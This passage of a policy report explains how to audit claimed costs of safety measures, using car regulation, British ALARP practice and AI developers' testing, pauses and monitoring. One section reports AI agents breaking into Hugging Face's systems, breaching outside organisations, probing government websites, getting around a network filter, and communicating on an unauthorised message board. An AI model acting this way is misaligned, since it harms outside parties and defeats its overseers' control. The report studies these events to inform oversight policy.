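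Payments to outsiders can also understate the cost of outside access. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, says it hasn't accepted payment from developers for its evaluations, although some have given it free access and computing credits. The developer still uses staff time and computing power to support the tests, but there is no invoice that would show outsiders the cost. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Neither appears to have published a budget for this.

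The time that safety testing takes may cost a company more than any other part of it. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check a forthcoming model, compared with six months for GPT-4. People familiar with the testing blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said it had made its evaluations more efficient. That could be true, since automated tests can replace some manual work, so the shorter schedule alone doesn't show how much testing OpenAI gave up.

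In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling highly capable AI. Fortune reported the next year, citing unnamed sources, that the research team never received anything close to that. The pledge shows how much OpenAI was willing to promise, but it is a poor guide to what testing costs, because the computing power was meant for research and most of it apparently never reached the team.

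### Anthropic's pause pledge

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a much more open-ended commitment, a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a dangerous model. Under the new version of its safety policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor. The argument was about competitive position, and Anthropic doesn't seem to have given an estimate of what a pause would cost.

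Without a figure, there is no estimate to judge as too high or inflated. The concern is still plausible, because the cost of a delay can depend heavily on competition. Suppose a new model would earn $10 million a day for 90 days, until newer models replace it. If a two-week delay shifts the whole sales period by two weeks, the company loses about $3 million in interest at 10% a year. If a rival's model still ends the sales on the original date, the company loses 14 days of sales, or $140 million.

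A pause by every developer would be closer to the $3 million case, so a developer that wouldn't pause alone has a reason to support a joint pause. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate the pace of AI development. Much of the $140 million goes to the rival that gains the customers, so that part is a cost to the company but not to society as a whole.

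Outsiders can't check a company's claim about its competitive position unless the company says how long a pause it assumes, how many customers it expects to lose and whether its rivals would also pause. Anthropic might have had good estimates of all three and kept them confidential, or it might have relied on judgement.

### The pauses of 2026

Later that year, both companies paused some of their work. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. Anthropic also found that its models had breached outside organisations during misconfigured tests.

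| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training of its latest models by trial and reward in preparation for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run of this kind | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking ability, and riskier kinds of training | Several weeks, described on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | From September, until it had better safeguards |

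OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Associated Press linked OpenAI's September pause to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer, while the Press Trust of India linked it to an agent that had got around a network filter on 20 September. Reuters later reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

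None of these companies' announcements seems to have given a figure for lost revenue or wasted computing power. The pauses show that a leading developer can stop part of its work for weeks and continue to operate. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after restarting its largest training run, but nobody outside the company knows when it would have released the model without the pause.

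The cost of idle computers is easier to estimate than the cost of lost sales. Suppose a company's computers cost $5 million a day, and a pause leaves 30% of them idle for two weeks. The company wastes $21 million, or much less if it uses those computers to answer customers' questions or run safety tests instead. A developer could publish the share of its computers that stood idle during a pause without revealing much about its models, and that would make claims about the cost of future pauses easier to check.

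These were also partial pauses that the companies chose and could end themselves. They are weak evidence of what a long pause imposed by a regulator would cost, especially if only one developer had to stop.

### Monitoring after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI widened its monitoring of agents after the attack, and it has said checking every tool use by GPT-6 Astra takes significant computing power. This doesn't show that cost was why it monitored less before. OpenAI doesn't appear to have given that reason publicly, and it may simply have thought its test environment was secure.

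At least part of the missing monitoring would probably have been cheap. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they weren't supposed to have. If these averaged 1,000 tokens each, a small model priced at $1 per million tokens could have read them all for about $70. Monitoring everything the agents did would have cost more, and staff would have had to investigate the alarms. But OpenAI didn't find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible for an attack that had begun on 11 July. An estimate of what monitoring costs should therefore also account for the damage and delay that earlier detection could have prevented.

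## How to audit a cost estimate

An auditor first has to find out what work and how many units an estimate covers, which year's prices it uses, and what the firm would have spent anyway. Ford's airbag figures, for example, were comparable only after adjustment for inflation and production volume. The auditor can then test the figure itself in several ways.

| Method | What the auditor needs | What it can catch | What it can miss |
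|---|---|---|---|
| Independent estimate | The full specification and separate price data | Padding, omitted work | Errors both estimators make |
| Supplier quote | A seller willing to commit to a price | Overpriced parts | Redesign and disruption |
| Teardown study | A finished product | Overpriced parts and labour | One-off engineering work |
| Sensitivity test | The calculation behind the total | Results that depend on one doubtful assumption | Options nobody thought of |
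| Reference class forecasting | Estimates and later costs of similar work | Habitual errors | Whatever makes this case different |
| Measuring again later | Data from before and after the requirement | Most errors, but after the decision | Requirements that regulators dropped |

### A second estimate

An independent estimator can price the same job without seeing the first estimate. Comparing what was priced with what the rule requires may be enough to find an error. For instance, carmakers' highest estimate for automatic braking included lidar and windscreen displays that the rule didn't require.

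If two estimates still differ, the auditor can change one assumption at a time to see how much each contributes to the gap, so that the two sides can debate those assumptions instead of the total. The invented sensor requirement from the first section cost $49 million a year under one set of assumptions and $120 million under another. Shorter production runs account for $35 million of the $71 million gap, and a baseline of zero accounts for $21 million. The other $15 million comes from applying the higher unit cost to the additional cars.

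After finding that NHTSA and EPA used different markups, GAO recommended that they standardise their methods, publish them for comment, and combine and update their databases of component costs. A common method makes estimates easier to compare, but any mistake in it affects both agencies' estimates. Independent estimators should therefore use the same specification but get their prices from different sources.

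GAO also pointed out that requirements can affect each other's costs. Safety equipment adds weight, for example, which makes fuel economy standards harder to meet. The agencies estimated each rule separately, so an independent estimate for one rule would probably leave out these effects too.

GAO later published a general guide to cost estimating, which it used to judge the NRC's estimate for filtered vents. The guide sets out twelve steps and says a reliable estimate should be comprehensive, well documented, accurate and credible. Making an estimate credible includes testing its assumptions and getting a second, independent estimate. Such a checklist can expose careless work, but passing or failing it doesn't prove an estimate right or wrong.

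### Quotes and teardowns

A supplier's quote is most useful if it is binding and covers the whole job. Asking for quotes at two production volumes lets the auditor separate fixed costs from variable ones. Suppose a supplier charges $90 per unit for 50,000 units and $54 for 500,000. If the price is a constant amount per unit plus a share of a fixed cost, the fixed cost is $2 million and the constant amount is $50. At a million units, the price should be about $52. An auditor who saw only the first quote would overestimate the cost of a requirement that covers every car.

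NHTSA proposed its teardown programme in 1975 and awarded the first contract in 1977. According to Tarbet, its contractors had covered nearly all the equipment that safety standards had added to cars and light trucks by 2001. The standards added $839 (in 2002 dollars) to the average 2001 car, or about 4% of its price, and $711 to the average light truck, or about 3%.

NHTSA calculated its markup from carmakers' annual reports. Variable costs were 74% of their sales revenue, which left 26% for everything else, including profit. Dividing 26 by 74 gives a markup of 35%. Dealers added about 11%, so the buyer paid about 1.5 times the variable cost (1.35 × 1.11).

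This company-wide average can be too low for a device with unusually high tooling costs. Tooling was only 2.5% of the carmakers' sales, so the markup allows about $1.35 for tooling on a sensor with $40 of parts and labour. In the invented example, tooling and testing cost $10 per car, and more if production runs are short. The contractors also looked for models that sold more than 50,000 a year, so the results are better evidence about mass-market cars than about the small product lines that worried carmakers.

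Some of the studies had weak samples. One contractor examined only two imported cars to estimate the cost of a side-impact standard for two-door cars. Contractors also sometimes took apart only vehicles built after a standard took effect, in some cases because money was short. In a study of 1982 trucks, the contractor therefore could not estimate the average cost increase.

Even a careful teardown needs a rule for deciding which equipment the standard caused. Tarbet excluded windscreen defrosters because cars had them long before NHTSA proposed to require them. She included side door beams that manufacturers installed voluntarily from 1969, four years before the standard took effect, because NHTSA had already announced its plans. She also assumed that a standard could never save money, since manufacturers would presumably have adopted a cheaper design without being told. An audit that assumes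 this cannot find savings like those researchers have suggested for a couple of workplace rules.

NHTSA later set a more precise cutoff, counting a technology as voluntary if it was in production by the 1 September before the agency published its proposal. An auditor should choose such a date before seeing the results, because moving it can change the rule's estimated cost even when the parts cost the same.

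### How wrong an assumption has to be

In a sensitivity test, the auditor changes the assumptions to see whether the decision would change. The sensor requirement's benefit is $60 million a year, so the auditor can calculate how far each assumption would have to move to raise the cost from $49 million to $60 million.

| Assumption | Starting value | Value that raises the cost to $60 million |
|---|---|---|
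| Cars using each design per year | 300,000 | About 117,000 |
| Cars that would have had the sensor anyway | 30% | 14% |
| Parts and labour per car | $40 | About $50 |
| Markup | 50% | 89% |

The cost would also reach $60 million if each design served 200,000 cars and 20% of cars would have had the sensor anyway, though neither change alone would be enough. An auditor who did only the tests above might miss this and think the result was fairly safe.

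The tests should include other ways to comply, because changing the price of a device by 20% won't show that firms could do without it. For most of the rules that Fraas and colleagues reviewed, firms used methods that EPA hadn't expected. Fraas and colleagues recommend testing highly uncertain numbers, describing the baseline better, using economic models of how firms make decisions, and analysing the period when a rule is being phased in.

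According to the HSE checklist in Britain, some of the numbers in a claim that a safety measure costs too much may be wrong by a factor of three or more. HSE doesn't find the claim compelling if the cost exceeds the limit by less than that factor, unless the firm has already used the most cautious value. In HSE's chemical plant example, the limit was about £93,000. An estimate of £200,000 would fail this test because it is only about 2.2 times the limit. The estimate would have to be about £280,000 to pass.

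### Correcting for past errors

Reference class forecasting multiplies an estimate by a factor taken from similar projects:

corrected estimate = original estimate × k

Here k is the ratio of later cost to original estimate in similar past cases. The average ratio gives an expected cost, and the ratio that 80% of past cases stayed within gives a budget with roughly an 80% chance of being enough.

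Suppose ten earlier equipment rules had ratios of actual to estimated cost of 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.4 and 2.2 (all invented). Their average is 0.95, so the $49 million estimate for the sensor becomes $46.6 million. Eight of the ten ratios were 1.1 or less, so the cautious budget is 1.1 times the estimate, or $53.9 million.

Adjustments based on real data are less consistent. In the 18 rules that Simpson examined, the average ratio of later cost to estimate was 1.11, which would raise the sensor's cost to about $54 million. But the total later cost of those rules was 85% of the total estimate, which would lower it to about $42 million. Many of the 18 rules came from a single Dutch plan and may have little in common with a car sensor.

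Positive train control provides a rough test of the method. The Federal Railroad Administration estimated that installation would cost $4.8 billion, and the later figure on the same basis was about $11 billion. Applying the average overrun for rail projects in Flyvbjerg's data raises the estimate to about $7 billion. If overruns are normally distributed, a budget with an 80% chance of being enough would be about $8.5 billion. The correction would have helped, but it would still have left at least 40% of the shortfall uncovered. This is a single case chosen after the outcome was known, so it is weak evidence that the method works in general.

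Firms that expect their estimates to be adjusted downward can offset the adjustment by submitting higher ones. Keeping a separate record of accuracy for each firm or trade association would discourage this, because a larger exaggeration now would lead to a larger adjustment next time. Such a record would require checking what the requirements eventually cost, which regulators seldom do.

### Which costs may count

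In Britain, a firm that doesn't want to adopt a safety measure must show that the measure is not reasonably practicable. According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* (ALARP means "as low as reasonably practicable"), the firm is presumed to have to adopt the measure, so an uncertain cost estimate counts against the firm.

HSE also accepts only costs that are necessary and sufficient to carry out the measure. These can include installation, training, maintenance and lost production, but not a luxury version of the equipment. The firm must subtract any savings and try to do the work during planned maintenance.

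Suppose a firm estimates that a machine guard would cost £500,000: £200,000 for equipment, £50,000 for training and £250,000 for a special shutdown. A £120,000 guard would be adequate, the firm could install it during the next planned shutdown, and it would save £30,000 in repairs. With training still at £50,000, the relevant cost is £140,000. If the benefit is worth £20,000 and the disproportion factor is 10, the limit is £200,000, so the firm must install the guard even though its original estimate was far above that limit.

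Lost production and postponed production also count differently. If work on an oil platform stops production for a few days, the oil is still in the ground. HSE lets the operator count interest on the delayed income and some extra operating costs, but not the full value of the oil. Postponing £2 million of oil for five years costs about £316,000 at a 3.5% discount rate.

The discount rate can favour safety too. HSE's 2003 figures discount future costs by at least 3.5% a year and health and safety benefits by no more than 1.5%, on the assumption that people will value safety more as they become richer. At those rates, maintenance costing £1,000 a year for 25 years counts as about £16,500, while safety benefits of £1,000 a year over the same period count as about £20,700. A firm that doesn't discount would put the maintenance at £25,000.

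A firm can also make a reasonable precaution look expensive by quoting the total for all its sites. Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), says firms should compare costs and benefits for each piece of equipment. If a £2,000 guard is worth fitting to one machine, the firm can't refuse on the grounds that fitting guards to all 5,000 similar machines would cost £10 million.

The order in which a firm considers its options can also affect whether it must adopt a measure. Suppose a £50,000 alarm removes 60% of a risk valued at £1 million, a £1.5 million redesign removes 90%, and the disproportion factor is 2. Compared with doing nothing, the redesign costs 1.67 times its benefit, so the firm must adopt it. But once the alarm is in place, the redesign adds only £300,000 of benefit and costs five times that much. HSE says firms should compare every option with the present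 situation, which keeps them from using a cheap measure to rule out a more effective one. An economist could object that the redesign costs £1.45 million more than the alarm and adds only £300,000 of benefit.

Inspectors also need their own cost data to challenge a firm's figures. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, now withdrawn, covered sites with major chemical hazards and describes one database of safety measures and another of their costs. An inspector could use these to ask what other measures the firm might take and to check any cost it gave as a reason for not taking them.

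### Removing an existing safeguard

Firms sometimes argue that a safeguard they already have is no longer worth its cost. *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014), published by the offshore industry's trade association, Oil & Gas UK, calls one version of this argument "reverse ALARP". For example, a safeguard breaks on an old platform, and the operator says the platform will close too soon to justify the repair.

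Suppose the safeguard prevents £10,000 of harm a year and the disproportion factor is 5. With 20 years left, the operator would have to spend up to £1 million, ignoring discounting. With two years left, the limit falls to £100,000, so a £200,000 repair would fail the test. Oil & Gas UK says the operator must still make the repair, because the safeguard was good practice when the operator installed it and firms can't use a cost-benefit calculation to avoid good practice. The operator may do without the safeguard if the reason for it has gone, for instance because the hazard no longer exists.

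HSE is slightly more flexible. It allows firms to relax controls when circumstances change, provided that risks remain as low as reasonably practicable. But *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, an HSE document for inspectors of hazardous sites, says this will be exceptional. Its two examples are new evidence that a substance is much less toxic than people thought and a large fall in the number of people at risk.

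Under these rules, an old plant that never had the safeguard might not have to add it, while an otherwise identical plant has to repair the one it has. Still, letting firms skip repairs because of cost would reward them for neglecting maintenance until a safeguard failed and then comparing the whole repair bill with a few remaining years of benefit.

### Measuring the cost again

Fraas and colleagues advise regulators adopting a rule to plan how they will measure its cost. The plan should cover what they want to measure, how they will measure it and what data they need. Without a plan, researchers have to study whichever industries keep good records.

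Before proposing the sensor requirement, the regulator could record the share of new cars that already have a sensor. It could then collect prices and sales from large and small carmakers in the first and fifth years. The first-year data would capture the cost of redesigning cars, and the fifth-year data would show how much prices had fallen. Planning this in advance is much easier than reconstructing the baseline five years later.

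American lawmakers have taken some steps in this direction. A 2018 law requires agencies to tell the Office of Management and Budget what data they intend to collect as evidence for policy. A Senate bill introduced in 2019 would have gone further by requiring agencies to plan a later study when they issued a significant rule, and then to conduct that study.

Germany routinely remeasures compliance costs. About two years after a federal law or regulation takes effect, the Federal Statistical Office asks the people and firms affected how much time and money they spend complying with it. The office compares their answers with the ministry's estimate, and has found both overestimates and underestimates. Because the checks are routine, the results depend less on which rules researchers choose to study. But the office relies partly on what firms report, and it can't measure the cost of requirements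 that never became law.

A regulator can learn something about the accuracy of cost estimates for requirements it drops by keeping the estimates and comparing them with actual costs in places that adopt the requirements. California could do this with the AI audits that Illinois requires.

### An invented audit of an AI developer's claim

Suppose a government proposes requiring outside experts to evaluate advanced AI models before release. A developer says this would cost $100 million and take eight weeks for its next model. Every figure in this example is invented.

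The auditor asks the developer to break down the total. The developer lists $18 million for computing power, $10 million for staff, $12 million for the evaluator's fee, and $60 million for the delay, based on $7.5 million of lost revenue a week.

The next step is to check the baseline. Of the $18 million for computing, $10 million would pay for tests that the developer's own safety policy already requires. The remaining $8 million is what customers would pay for the computing power, which costs the developer only $4 million to provide. The right figure is $4 million if the developer has idle computers, but closer to $8 million if it would have to turn customers away. The staff estimate covers 100 people for eight weeks, but 60 of them would spend that time preparing for internal tests anyway. That leaves $4 million for the other 40.

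The auditor then asks an evaluator to price the tests the government has proposed. The evaluator makes a binding offer of $7 million. It also needs a $2 million secure workspace, which the developer had forgotten to include. An auditor who looked only for exaggeration would have missed this omission.

The schedule matters most. The developer assumed it would finish three weeks of internal tests before an eight-week outside evaluation began. Those eight weeks included two for preparation, four for testing and two for writing the report. But the evaluator can prepare during training and test the model at the same time as the developer. The outside tests and report then take six weeks after training ends. The developer would have needed three of those weeks anyway, so the evaluation adds three weeks of delay instead of eight.

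Doing half the outside tests on an unfinished version of the model might reduce the three weeks to one. But later training could change the model's behaviour, so those tests would give less assurance about the version customers use. The auditor therefore keeps the three-week figure.

Lost revenue also overstates the cost of a delay, because the developer doesn't pay for the computing power those sales would have required. After subtracting that expense, each lost week costs $4.5 million, so three weeks cost $13.5 million. That is the cost if competitors take those sales permanently. If a year's worth of sales is instead delayed by three weeks, the cost is about $1.4 million in interest at 10% a year. HSE makes the same distinction between lost and postponed oil production.

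| Item | Developer's claim | Audit, low | Audit, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | $18 million | $4 million | $8 million |
| Staff | $10 million | $4 million | $4 million |
| Evaluator's fee | $12 million | $7 million | $7 million |
| Secure workspace | Left out | $2 million | $2 million |
| Delay | $60 million | $1.4 million | $13.5 million |
| Total | $100 million | $18.4 million | $34.5 million |
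| Added time | 8 weeks | 3 weeks | 3 weeks |

The audited cost is about a fifth to a third of the claimed cost. Correcting the estimated delay from eight weeks to three accounts for $37.5 million of the reduction, more than any other correction. An auditor with only a few days should therefore start with the project schedule rather than the price of computing power.

The audit doesn't show that the developer deliberately inflated its estimate. Its staff may have assumed, without asking the evaluator, that the evaluation would start after their own tests. An earlier internal plan that allowed three weeks for the same work would be much better evidence that they knew the estimate was too high.

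The quote could also prove too low if the requirement covered every developer at once and evaluators raised their prices. If the evaluation found a serious danger, fixing it might delay the release by months. The delay would be a cost of making the model safe, and a developer that found the problem itself would face the same cost without the evaluation.

### Checking the overhead of a technical safeguard

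Claims about a safeguard's overhead need a different audit, because the developer can measure the overhead directly but has many choices about how. A percentage is hard to interpret unless the developer also reports the test conditions.

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Comparison model | The same classifier adds a larger percentage to the cost of a cheap model than to that of an expensive one |
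| Hardware and how busy it was | Extra calculations may take little extra time if the chips would otherwise be waiting for data |
| Real traffic | Test questions can differ from customers' questions in length and subject |
| Degree of optimisation | A prototype may do work that a finished system can avoid |
| Level of protection | A developer can make a safeguard cheaper by making it weaker |

Anthropic's 23.7% figure for its classifiers depends on the comparison model. The same classifiers would have added only about 5% to the cost of a model five times as expensive. Their cost also fell later with optimisation, so an auditor could ask for the cost of the current version and an estimate for a version that engineers had spent a fixed time improving. The second figure would be less certain but closer to HSE's idea of counting only what is necessary.

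The cost and protection figures should also describe the same version of a safeguard. For example, one version might add 10% to running costs and stop 95 out of 100 attacks, while another adds 2% and stops 70. The second is much cheaper but lets six times as many attacks through. A developer opposing a requirement might quote only the 10% cost, and a developer advertising its products might quote the 2% cost alongside the first version's 95 blocked attacks.

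### Secrecy, independence and the cost of auditing

An audit of an AI developer could require its computing costs, release schedule and sales forecasts, which competitors would like to see. The developer could show these to an auditor in confidence, and the auditor could publish the method, the final range and the size of each correction. In the invented example, the public might learn that planned work made up more than half of the computing cost, without learning the developer's prices. Only a second auditor with the same access could fully check the result.

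The choice of auditor affects how much to trust the audit. An auditor paid by the developer may favor its estimate in order to be hired again, and an auditor that also sells evaluations may quote a low price to help the requirement pass. A regulator could choose the auditor, fund the audit with a fee on all developers, and bar the auditor from bidding for the evaluation. The regulator should also ask the auditor to look as hard for overestimates as for underestimates, since firms already challenge estimates that are too low.

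Auditing every estimate in detail would be wasteful. Stephens and Round (2017), in *Integrating ALARP and Inherent Safety into Fast-Track Design*, tested a simpler way to record safety decisions on an industrial design project, using a short decision chart and register. Only 11% of the items needed a detailed assessment. The design engineers, not the safety team, raised about 70% of the safety decisions. The early reviews also took place before major design choices had made safer options too expensive. This was one project, and Round worked for the company running it, but the result suggests that most decisions don't need a full cost-benefit analysis.

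A regulator can use the same idea to decide which estimates to audit. Suppose it is about to drop the sensor requirement because the estimated cost is $84 million and the benefit is $60 million. It thinks there is a 20% chance that the true cost is $49 million, in which case dropping the requirement would lose $11 million in net benefits a year. If an audit has a 50% chance of finding such an error, it is worth 0.2 × 0.5 × $11 million, or $1.1 million for each year the requirement would be in force. A $300,000 audit would be well worth the money. If the estimate were $300 million and the auditor could see no plausible way to bring it below $60 million, the regulator could skip the audit.
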